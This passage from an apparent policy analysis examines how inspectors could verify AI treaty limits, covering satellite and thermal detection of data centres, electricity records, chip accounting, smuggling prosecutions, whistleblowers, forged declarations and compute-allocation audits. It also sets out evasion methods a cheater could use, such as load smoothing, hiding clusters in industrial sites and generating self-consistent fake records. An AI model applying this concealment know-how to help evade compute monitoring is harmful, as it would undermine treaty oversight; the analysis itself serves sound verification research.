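Whether a 10 MW detection limit is good enough depends on the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten list proposals to prohibit training runs above limits ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents would take less than three days to reach $10^{24}$ operations, about 290 days to reach $10^{26}$ and almost eight years to reach $10^{27}$. An inspector enforcing the highest limit could largely ignore individual sites too small for satellites to recognise, but a 1 MW site could exceed the lowest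 limit in only 29 days.

### Heat from orbit

Ordinary images reveal little about whether a building is in use, but thermal images could help. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run and need cooling around the clock. They think that within a year, inspectors could use satellites to look for this pattern. They add that ordinary images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

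Until recently, civilian thermal images were too coarse for this job. A thermal pixel from the Landsat 8 satellite is 100 metres across, so it covers five times the area of the 10 MW site described above. SatVu's HotSat-2 satellite, launched on 30 March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres and would cover the same site with about 160 pixels. The Federation of American Scientists expects that resolution to show useful signatures from buildings and equipment.

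So far this is an expectation. The Federation suggests thermal imaging as a topic for further research, and *Growing Satellite Data Applications for the Energy Sector* (Friedland and Holloway, 2025) leaves tracking the heat of several data centres over time for future work. Without published tests that cover both factories and data centres, an inspector cannot say how many bakeries, cold stores or chemical plants would look like data centres.

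### Electricity records

A data centre also draws a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An inspector with access to utility records could look for this high, steady load. The researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimate with 70 per cent confidence that there are 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The estimate is probably too low because it misses some corporate and Chinese facilities.

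A utility can see a 10 MW load, but the load's size does not prove that the customer is training AI. Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also draw power continuously, as do cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW.

Even so, the records could greatly narrow the search, since few of a country's buildings use 10 MW around the clock. Inspectors could examine a few hundred or even a few thousand customers one by one, but not a million buildings. This advantage disappears for small sites. Pilz and Heim estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide are above 0.1 MW, and the United States alone has millions of mid-size commercial customers among which an operator could hide a load of that size.

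The load may also vary more than the theory suggests. Epoch AI finds that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of a site's capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Machine learning might recognise finer patterns in hourly data, for example by distinguishing a cryptocurrency mine that switches off when electricity is expensive from a cluster that never does. There appears to be no published test of this method for finding data centres, so claims about its accuracy are guesses.

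A concealer can stay out of the utility's records by generating its own power. Koopmanschap and Barten regard this as relatively straightforward at any size, and add that policies encouraging companies to bring their own generation may make it look normal. But on-site generation makes the site easier to see from above, because large generators are visible, as the turbine count in Memphis showed, and they add to the site's heat. If gas turbines turn 40 per cent of their fuel's energy into electricity, a 130 MW site burns 325 MW of fuel, nearly all of which ends up as heat.

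### What hiding costs

A cheater can hide a data centre in a mine or an excavated cavity, where ordinary satellite images cannot show the halls, but the heat and the excavated rock still have to come out. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already use geophysical methods to detect underground construction. Seismic sensors might also pick up vibrations from cooling machinery, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that they have to be placed near the site. Inspectors could therefore use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. Even at close range, damping the vibrations could prevent detection.

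Putting the cluster on the seabed would hide its heat better, but at a much higher cost. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, consider a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents drawing 150 to 200 MW. Their estimate of how much it warms the water amounts to

$$\Delta T = \frac{Q}{s \times v \times w \times d}$$

where $Q$ is the heat released each second, $s$ the energy needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, $v$ the speed of the current, $w$ the width of the cluster and $d$ the depth of water that the heat mixes into. Even for 200 MW from a cluster only 100 metres wide, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the warming to about 0.3 °C, which is within natural variation. In calm fresh water, 150 MW could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C. In most open coastal water, then, a thermal satellite would probably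 see nothing.

A cluster hidden at sea would be hard to keep running. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100 chips, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. Common repairs, such as reseating a connector, have to be done by hand. Laying the power cable would also attract attention, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can do it. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more likely build underground or use an ordinary industrial building.

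Hiding a cluster inside an existing industrial site is the easiest of these options. Equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, staff can come and go without attracting notice, and there may be little to build. If a 130 MW cluster moved into a smelter that normally uses 500 MW, the smelter would have to cut its own consumption by about a quarter or explain the increase. An inspector who knows how much metal the smelter sells can check whether its electricity use makes sense. A cheater could also hide an undeclared cluster inside a declared data centre, where heat and power demand are expected. Baker and colleagues propose checking such buildings against their designs to find hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities.

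Spreading the work over many small sites weakens each site's signature but gives the concealer more chances to make a mistake. If a concealer uses 100 sites of 1,000 H100-equivalents, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the inspector has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. The sites also have to exchange data during training, which slows the work unless the developers use methods that need little communication. Baker and colleagues observe that whistleblower programmes and checks on the custody of chips could still work against such a network.

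Load smoothing, here meaning any reshaping of power demand to resemble that of another business, requires extra time or equipment. A cluster that runs at half power for 12 hours a night does only three-quarters of its normal work, so a 29-day run takes 39 days. Alternatively, batteries can supply part of the load at night. Making a constant 130 MW load look a quarter higher by day and a quarter lower by night would require about 390 megawatt-hours of storage, which is a large installation.

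### Where AI helps each side

AI helps inspectors most with work that people can already do, but slowly. Epoch AI uses AI tools to find permits and other documents about a site. Similar tools could compare every new image of a region with the previous one, or check a factory's heat and electricity use against its reported output. Analysts already combine radar images with ships' position signals to find vessels that have switched off their transponders. Teague and colleagues suggest watching cable-laying ships in the same way.

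AI helps a concealer most where success depends on looking ordinary. It could help design an electricity schedule that matches a real factory's, or test a planned building against commercial image classifiers. That test would be less reliable against an inspector's secret classifier, and a building that looks ordinary from above may still have the wrong temperature at night. AI could also help a concealer manage repairs in a buried or underwater cluster, but it cannot reduce the heat that a given amount of electricity produces.

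AI is more useful to the inspector at 100 MW, where the site leaves a large physical trace and the main difficulty is finding it among millions of images. At 1 MW, better software helps much less because the site looks like a hotel, and a closer reading of the same image may add nothing. Between 10 and 100 MW, the benefit is less clear. Automated search is well suited to finding an undisguised site, but it could miss one inside a working factory unless the inspector also has electricity records or some other lead.

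### More computing per watt

Chips are also becoming more efficient, which helps the concealer whether or not either side uses AI. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment. With 100 MW of computing equipment, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore draw about 130 MW. If performance per watt rose by a factor of 1.6 each year, the same work would fit within 10 MW after

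$$t = \frac{\ln(130/10)}{\ln 1.6} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}.$$

The rate of 1.6 is an assumption. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that capacity per watt improves by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate the same reduction would take about seven years. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. That implies a factor of about 1.65 a year, at which the reduction would take about five years.

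These dates apply only to a concealer with the newest chips. Horinger now needs about 2.1 kilowatts of power for computing per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 at Omaha, and Epoch AI's projection for early 2028 implies about 2.5. A country limited to such hardware would have to hide a much larger site to do the same work. Chips already in a hidden building do not become more efficient, so the concealer would benefit from the trend only by continuing to acquire new ones without the inspector noticing.

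## Following chips, purchases and people

A concealer who wants newer chips depends on very few factories. As Koopmanschap and Barten point out, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Inspectors who know what leaves the factories could follow chips to their buyers without first finding the building that houses them.

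### The chip balance

Inspectors can treat chips the way an accountant treats stock:

$$U = P - L - D$$

where $P$ is the number of chips produced, $L$ the number that inspectors have located, $D$ the number destroyed, and $U$ the number unaccounted for. If the other terms are right, a hidden cluster can be no bigger than $U$.

Public estimates leave millions of AI chips untraced to a particular company. In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten applied this reasoning to Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them smaller known companies and some unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000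 chips, each able to finish the illustrative training run in 29 days.

They call these units chips, but the totals match Epoch AI's figures for H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), for example, puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total. An inspector in a data centre counts physical chips, and that count can be very different. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that in the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the TPU chips it makes for Google, which together have the capacity of 2 million H100s.

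An inspector also needs to know where a chip is, not only who owns it. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI had traced only 15 per cent of the total, or about 3 million chips, to identified facilities. That share has since risen to 46 per cent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* does not cover location, and it lists rented chips under the cloud company, whoever is using them. If $L$ means chips that an inspector could visit, it is much smaller than 15.7 million.

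A small percentage error can hide a large cluster, because the balance subtracts one large number from another. Two per cent of 20.2 million is 404,000, enough for four clusters of 100,000. To rule out even one such cluster, inspectors would need to get the balance right to within 0.5 per cent.

Public data are much less accurate than that. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. Epoch AI's analysts have also had to correct errors that arose without anyone trying to deceive them. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its ownership data records that in April they removed around a million H100-equivalents, about 5 per cent of the total, because they had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from the "Other" category. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data records that a month earlier they cut the estimate for one Amazon chip from about 2.5 million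 units to 1.4 million, after taking account of Amazon's own disclosures.

Chips in transit add more uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 16 million were operating, assuming a three-month delay. The other 4 million were between the seller and a working data centre, and a concealer would need to divert only 2.5 per cent of them to build a cluster of 100,000. Epoch AI also makes no explicit allowance for retired chips. The omission hardly affects an estimate of sales, but an inspector would need proof of destruction, because a concealer could report working chips as scrapped.

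These totals are for the end of 2025. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total stock grew at the same rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and a 2 per cent error would then equal one million of them.

A treaty could replace these estimates with lists of serial numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system that would track every new chip from fabrication to installation in a monitored facility, and they expect it to be technically sufficient today because few factories are involved. Software could then compare the lists and identify any missing chips and their last known holder. But the system would not cover chips already sold, and a country that makes its own chips would have to let inspectors into its factories.

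### Smuggled chips

A balance can account for every chip and still be wrong about where some of them are. The 1.12 million attributed to China is 5.5 per cent of the total, which matches Epoch AI's April estimate that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent. That estimate left out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. If a front company in Southeast Asia bought the chips, the accounts could show them as sold to a known owner while they were running in another country.

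The estimate combines two methods. One adds up the chips in cases from indictments and news reports, which come to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and raises that total to about 530,000 to account for undiscovered cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's grey market by the number of chips each sells, and gives about 700,000.

The first method needs a detection probability, and Epoch AI uses a median of about 25 per cent. Its range starts at 10 per cent, and the report gives both 60 and 80 per cent as the upper end. The median draws on an analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud rather than on direct measurement. It also counts cases discovered long after the chips had gone.

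The second method would be less useful to a treaty inspector. Selling these chips is not illegal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can count them. A secret state programme would have no reason to advertise.

### Looking for suspicious buyers

Banks look for money laundering by linking accounts, owners and payments that seem harmless on their own. Inspectors could use the same approach for chips. Software would first work out which records refer to the same company, despite different spellings, alphabets and addresses. Language models make this matching cheaper. The software would then connect each company to its directors, shipments and payments, and give a high score to combinations that make little sense, such as a new firm that buys thousands of servers but has no data centre. Investigators would start with the highest scores.

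Trade statistics can show where to look. Two countries should record roughly the same trade with each other, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the largest American smuggling case, the missing $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI says the gap is consistent with smuggling, but it does not prove it. Customs codes also do not distinguish AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs, as World Trade Atlas notes.

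A sudden jump in trade is even harder to interpret. Taiwan's computer exports to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366 per cent in a year, according to Tom's Hardware. Smuggling could explain some of the increase, but so could new Malaysian data centres or companies buying before American rules changed.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, used public documents and trade data to trace diverted chips at the company level. It considers its count of chips almost certainly too low, because it covered only six months of government records and included only chips that the documents mentioned explicitly.

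Software that looks for chip smuggling appears to have no published error rates. Developers also have few confirmed cases to train or test it on. BusinessToday's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* counts 17 defendants in six American investigations under the Trump administration. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) finds that existing laws make detailed data hard to collect.

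Still, screening buyers should be easier than screening buildings, because there are fewer buyers. Suppose that 100,000 companies buy servers and 50 of them are fronts. Software that flags 90 per cent of the fronts and 1 per cent of the honest companies would produce 45 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones. Investigators could ask every flagged company where its servers are and who supplies the electricity.

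AI can invent a front company's own paperwork, but it can't change the records of a foreign port, bank or utility without access to them. A government can falsify more records than a smuggler can, because it controls its own customs service and company register. China's statistics revealed the Malaysian gap, but a government hiding a treaty violation could leave the imports out of its own. Inspectors would need records from countries it doesn't control.

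### What happened in the smuggling cases

In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that people went to great lengths to fool an audit. They charged three men in March 2026, and the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme in detail. The defendants are presumed innocent. WTOP News' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, identifies the server manufacturer involved as Supermicro, where one defendant was a senior vice president. Supermicro, which prosecutors did not charge, said that the alleged conduct broke its rules and that it was cooperating.

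Prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company they call Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. They say false documents named it as the end user, and a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

To satisfy the manufacturer's compliance team, the defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of dummy servers, which were non-working physical copies. According to TechRadar's account of the indictment, the person responsible for an audit in August 2025 was elsewhere, at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and received photos and videos of the dummies instead. The US Commerce Department's export-control bureau later told Supermicro that Company-1 was diverting its orders. A second audit again involved dummies, and the bureau put a hold on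 shipments. Before a government inspection, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. The Justice Department did not explain in its announcement how the bureau first learnt of the diversion.

An attempted purchase through Thailand failed much earlier. The buyers tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, for about $170 million, and used Thai companies as the supposed purchasers. Nvidia and Supermicro tipped off the authorities, according to the criminal complaint cited by The Daily Signal. Nvidia says in CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that the buyers failed its checks and received no chips from it.

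A third case relied mainly on false paperwork. In November 2025 federal authorities arrested four men accused of sending chips from Alabama through Malaysia and Thailand to China (Fortune, 2025). The Justice Department alleged falsified paperwork and fake contracts, according to MCAC's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The front company was Janford Realtor, and sellers received wire transfers from China, according to Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* (2025). Epoch AI counts 400 older chips in this case, equivalent to only 126 H100s.

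The investigation of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, resembles the chip balance on a small scale. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only 86,000 at its sites. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, after its monitoring systems detected suspicious activity, BusinessToday reports. Its agents visited the company and interviewed its chief executive in June 2025. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, but the government announced no charges in its statement. The gap is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the missing chips went to China.

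### Would AI have changed the outcome?

In the Supermicro case, better software might have flagged the orders sooner. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 ordered servers containing about 80,000 chips. At an H100's rated power of 0.7 kW, the chips alone would draw 56 MW. A whole data centre would need about 112 MW, using Epoch AI's rule of thumb of doubling the chips' power. Prosecutors allege that Company-1 had nowhere to store or use so many servers. Software that compared orders with electricity contracts could have flagged this while the orders were still coming in, if local utilities had shared their records.

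Better software would have helped less in the August audit, where the auditor could have exposed the dummies by visiting and switching a few on. If an inspector accepts pictures as evidence, AI helps the cheater, because generating a convincing video of a full warehouse should cost far less than building thousands of replicas. Image analysis might catch some fakes, but the inspector would do better to pick servers at random and check that they run.

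In the Thai case, the sellers' own checks worked without AI, but the buyers might have passed them if they had invented more convincing histories. Similarly, software that linked company records to purchases would probably flag Janford Realtor, an apparent estate agent, for buying AI chips, but a smuggler with an AI assistant could easily have picked a better name.

A warning also has to reach someone willing to act on it, and sellers make money from the orders they are supposed to question. *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026) reports that 15 security and AI policy specialists sent the Justice Department a letter asking it to investigate whether Nvidia kept selling to customers after seeing evidence of diversion. Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment on the letter.

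EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds recurring methods, including companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods. These are the methods of commercial smugglers who got caught, so they are a poor sample of what a government could do. Even so, Company-1 was buying servers by the end of 2024 at the latest and could still pass an audit the following August. Detection that takes seven months would come far too late to stop a 29-day training run on chips already installed, though it might come soon enough if the concealer still has to finish a building.

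### Staff, interviews and whistleblowers

Anyone who works on a secret project can expose it. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people matter to frontier AI development. Intelligence agencies could look for unusual hiring, and inspectors could monitor public research, as the IAEA already does with scientific literature. AI makes it practical to follow the publications, jobs and conference appearances of that many people. A sudden stop in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, and concluded that their governments were probably working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI, because companies routinely keep their research secret.

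Inspectors can also question people. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at a facility, and Scher suggests that a researcher's home country could oversee such interviews to prevent abuse. Baker and colleagues point out that interviews work only if the people interviewed cannot lie convincingly. Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. AI might make lies easier to detect, but a government could use the same tools to coach its staff for interviews.

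Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Someone who exposes a secret state programme risks far more than a job, so Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families.

The number of insiders matters enormously. If each has a chance $q$ of exposing the project in a year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $n$ insiders does so is

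$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

The table uses illustrative values of $q$, not measured ones.

| Insiders | One year, $q$ = 0.1% | Three years, $q$ = 0.1% | One year, $q$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 95% | 99% |
| 50 | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 5% |

With 50 insiders, $q$ would have to rise to 2 per cent, twenty times the original rate, to give the inspector the same 63 per cent chance as with a thousand. Rewards and asylum might raise $q$ somewhat, but the concealer can lower it by choosing loyal people. The concealer can also reduce $n$ by telling most of the staff very little. If only a tenth of 1,000 employees understand what they are working on, the yearly chance falls from 63 to about 10 per cent. Whistleblowers are most useful while the project is still in preparation, because at $q$ = 0.1 per cent even a thousand insiders have only about an 8 per cent chance of exposing it during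 a 29-day run.

### When AI does the research

Automated research would help cheaters even if they forged no records and sent no false signals. If AI systems did the work of 950 out of 1,000 researchers, the yearly chance of exposure in the table would fall from 63 to 5 per cent. There would also be fewer people to recruit or interview. A small team would not look suspicious, because honest laboratories would be cutting research staff for commercial reasons.

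Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time an agreement enters into force. He considers them much harder to detect than human researchers, especially smaller models that run on consumer hardware. Monitoring computing power would not always reveal the research either. He cites an analysis that found developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for around half of the new methods used in two prominent models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations needs far more, but the research that makes the run worthwhile may be hard to detect from outside the building.

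Automation also helps inspectors because, as Scher notes, intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. An inspector could demand complete records from a declared AI research system, a level of monitoring no human employee would tolerate. This helps little with an undeclared system, because its owner would never hand over the records.

A large cluster also still needs people to build and supply it. Electricians, construction crews, drivers and customs brokers see part of the project, and technicians have to make repairs by hand. The alleged Supermicro scheme needed company executives, brokers and a logistics firm just to move the servers. Most of these people would not know what the chips were for, but an electrician who has wired a 130 MW hall knows that it exists. If the hall is missing from the declaration, an inspector only needs to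 learn from the electrician that it exists.

Construction workers are much less useful to inspectors when a cheater uses a declared data centre, because they built it openly. The technicians who replace broken parts cannot tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one. Only the people who run the software know which it is, and automation could reduce them to a handful.

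## Checking declarations for invented records

If few people know what a declared data centre is running, inspectors depend heavily on the operator's own records. A declaration for one month might list 10,000 chips, thousands of computing jobs, the electricity used and the customers served. An operator who hides forbidden training among this work has to omit or invent some of the records. Inspectors can check whether the records agree with each other, whether the numbers look invented, whether the site resembles similar sites, and whether the records match others that the operator does not control.

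### Consistency, digits and similar sites

The simplest check is arithmetic. In 30 days, 10,000 chips can supply at most 7.2 million chip-hours, so a log whose jobs add up to more is false. Inspectors can also look for records that contradict each other, such as two jobs fully occupying the same chip at once, or an engineer launching a computing job before joining the company. Avoiding such contradictions is hard for a human forger because every new record has to fit all the others. A thousand invented records form almost half a million pairs, and any pair might contain a contradiction.

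Software that generates every record from one fictional schedule avoids most contradictions. It can also run the inspector's likely checks in advance and correct any records that fail. Consistency checks would still catch careless operators and honest mistakes, but passing them is weak evidence that a declaration is true.

Auditors also look for numbers that people have made up. Benford's law, named after the physicist Frank Benford, describes how often each first digit appears in many naturally occurring sets of numbers:

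$$\Pr(d)=\log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

where $d$ is a digit from 1 to 9. About 30 per cent of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. Someone who invents figures and spreads the first digits evenly ends up at a total variation distance of 0.27 from the law. By the formula for repeated observations, a hundred independent entries would raise the distance to at least 0.976, which is enough to catch almost every such forger.

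Bernhard Rauch and colleagues applied Benford's law to government statistics in *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (2011). Among the euro countries, Greece had reported the figures that deviated most from the law. The European Commission had already exposed Greek misreporting, so the test agreed with a known case rather than discovering a new one. Joseph Deckert and colleagues (2011), however, judged the law problematic at best for detecting election fraud.

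Benford's law works best for quantities that range over several orders of magnitude, as the sizes of computing jobs may do. It fails for the hourly power readings of a steady 10 MW site. If those readings all lie between 9 and 11 MW, every one starts with 9 or 1, and an honest operator fails the test. A dishonest operator can pass the test, however many entries the inspector checks, by having software draw the invented numbers from the right distribution.

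Comparison with similar sites has a different weakness, which is that honest sites differ a lot. At 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, the range Epoch AI gives as typical, an honest 10 MW site might use 4,320 to 5,760 megawatt-hours (MWh) in 30 days. The difference of 1,440 MWh is enough to run 2,000 of the site's 10,000 chips at full power for the month, so an operator could hide a good deal of work without leaving the normal range. Generative models make this easier, since a model trained on the records of honest sites can produce a typical set for a dishonest one. A large state or company would have plenty of honest records to train on.

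All of these checks compare the declaration with itself or with a pattern that the concealer can learn. AI may help inspectors find subtler patterns, but the concealer can learn those too, unless the inspectors keep them secret.

### A fifth of the work

An outside record is more useful because the forger has to match a quantity that someone else measured. Suppose that all 10,000 chips run at full load and the site draws 10 MW. In 30 days it uses

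$$10\ \text{MW} \times 720\ \text{hours} = 7{,}200\ \text{MWh}.$$

If the operator secretly uses a fifth of the chips for forbidden training, the permitted work accounts for 5,760 MWh, and the operator has to explain the other 1,440 MWh. Nearly all of that energy leaves the building as heat. If the site removes the heat by evaporating water, it needs about 2,100 cubic metres of extra water, which should appear in its cooling records. The number of records that conflict with the declaration depends on what the operator lies about.

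| What the operator claims about the 2,000 chips | Electricity | Cooling | Chip purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site never had them | 1,440 MWh too high | Too high | 2,000 chips too many |
| They were switched off | 1,440 MWh too high | Too high | Match |
| They served customers | Match | Match | Match |

To claim that the chips do not exist, the operator has to falsify utility, cooling and purchase records by consistent amounts. Claiming they were switched off is easier, and claiming they were on but idle is easier still. If idle chips drew a fifth of their full power, the discrepancy would shrink to 1,152 MWh.

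The energy check cannot detect invented customers, because the energy total is correct and only the description is false. Inspectors would then need evidence from the customers' side, such as payments or network traffic, or they could recompute a sample of the jobs.

The operator could also exaggerate how much electricity the permitted jobs used. To hide 1,440 MWh this way, it would have to overstate every real job by a quarter. Inspectors can catch this only if they can predict a job's consumption more accurately than that. If their predictions were accurate to within 5 per cent, they could limit the hidden share to just under 5 per cent of the site's electricity. Baker and colleagues list this kind of prediction as an unsolved research problem. AI could help by learning from measured jobs how much power a given program should draw on a given cluster.

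Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem. The IAEA compares the material recorded in a plant's books with what it can measure, and checks whether measurement error could explain the difference. It has also tried machine learning on camera footage and open-source documents, but neither task tests how well software recognises invented records.

A government may own the utility that issues a site's electricity bills, so treaty inspectors would want their own meters on the site's power supply. The inspected state would have to agree to the meters.

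Inspectors would have to cover many sites even with a perfect energy check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes *compute accounting*, in which a data centre keeps a registry of what its chips did, inspectors verify the entries, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. The illustrative run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 69 million H100 chip-hours. If the chips in the example are H100s, misreporting what a fifth of them did would hide that many chip-hours in four years at one site, or in a month across about 50 such sites.

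### A plan for logging everything

The most detailed recent proposal for such a registry covers companies, not states. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) calls for AI companies to disclose, perhaps every two weeks, what share of their computing goes to each purpose, and to let an independent auditor check the figures. This is meant to let a company prove that it has moved computing from making AI more capable to serving customers and doing safety research.

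Each company would keep a database of all its computing. Every entry would list the chip type, the time window and the number of GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The entry for a research job would also list its owner, code and datasets, and link to any jobs or AI agents it started. An entry for inference would also list the account, the model and the amount of text processed. If the inference was for a customer, the entry would also note whether the results feed into training. The company would keep transcripts except where it has promised a customer not to retain data.

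AI and human reviewers would then classify each job by whether it contributes to capabilities, and convert computing on different chips into a common unit. In Dean and Larsen's example of a company that is not slowing down, 64 per cent of computing goes to capabilities research, 19 per cent to customers, 4 per cent to classifiers that look for misuse, 4 per cent to other research, and 7 per cent is idle. The links between entries help an auditor, because a cheater who invents a job must also invent its owner, code and parent process. But the cheater can use software to invent those too, and an entry without a transcript leaves less to check.

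Dean and Larsen consider this baseline too weak to verify a slowdown. A company has little reason to falsify statistics it merely publishes, but under a cap it gains a research advantage from every GPU-hour it mislabels. They are especially worried about computing outside the company's own systems and about capabilities work classified as something else. Both can happen without anyone explicitly deciding to deceive, since a cap gives staff a reason to interpret the rules generously. The plan also leaves some risk of executives lying and of conspiracies that the leadership does not know about.

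One safeguard is to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects outside capabilities research, drawn at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a tenth of that computing really belongs to capabilities work, the chance that at least one mislabelled project appears in the sample is

$$1-0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

This helps only if reviewers can recognise the project from its description. If AI-written descriptions are convincing enough that reviewers detect only one in five, the chance of catching the company in one round falls to 45 per cent. Repeated disclosures would give the auditor more chances, unless the same description fools reviewers every time.

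Dean and Larsen argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 per cent even when companies have strong incentives to cheat. They estimated this figure rather than measuring it in a trial. Lifland (2026) writes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that, to achieve it, an auditor has to confirm both that the visible computing follows the claimed allocation and that no computing is hidden. The 6 per cent therefore has to cover missing chips as well as mislabelled jobs. It also has to cover honest disagreement over what counts as capabilities research, which the plan describes as hard to define.

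The importance of the 6 per cent error depends on whether it is a percentage of all computing or of the reported share. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the plan, considers a cap of 15 per cent on capabilities work. If the error is a percentage of all computing, a company that reports 15 per cent might really be at 21 per cent, which is two-fifths above the cap. If it is a percentage of the reported share, the company would be at about 16 per cent.

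A limit on individual training runs is harder to enforce with this margin. In a fleet like Google's, with around 5 million H100-equivalents, six per cent is 300,000, enough to complete the illustrative run in about ten days. A whole forbidden run would fit within the permitted error of a single two-week report. For a company with 500,000 H100-equivalents, the same run would take more than three months on six per cent of the fleet.

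Six per cent would still be a large improvement on having no audit, and may be good enough to slow an industry down. Applying that figure to a treaty between rivals would require new evidence, because the plan relies partly on legal liability to discourage false reports, and a government that cheats controls its own courts. Larsen and Dean write that they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

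### Can training logs prove how a model was made?

An operator who declares a training run could also hand over its history. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed using such a history to settle disputes over who had trained a model. While training, the developer regularly saves the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and records the data and settings used between one save and the next. A checker selects some of these intervals, repeats the training from the saved weights, and accepts the log if

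$$\lVert W'_{k+1}-W_{k+1}\rVert \le \delta$$

where $W_{k+1}$ is the developer's next set of saved weights, $W'_{k+1}$ the checker's result, and $\delta$ a small tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the same computation can give slightly different results on different chips. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a log would cost at least as much as training the model honestly.

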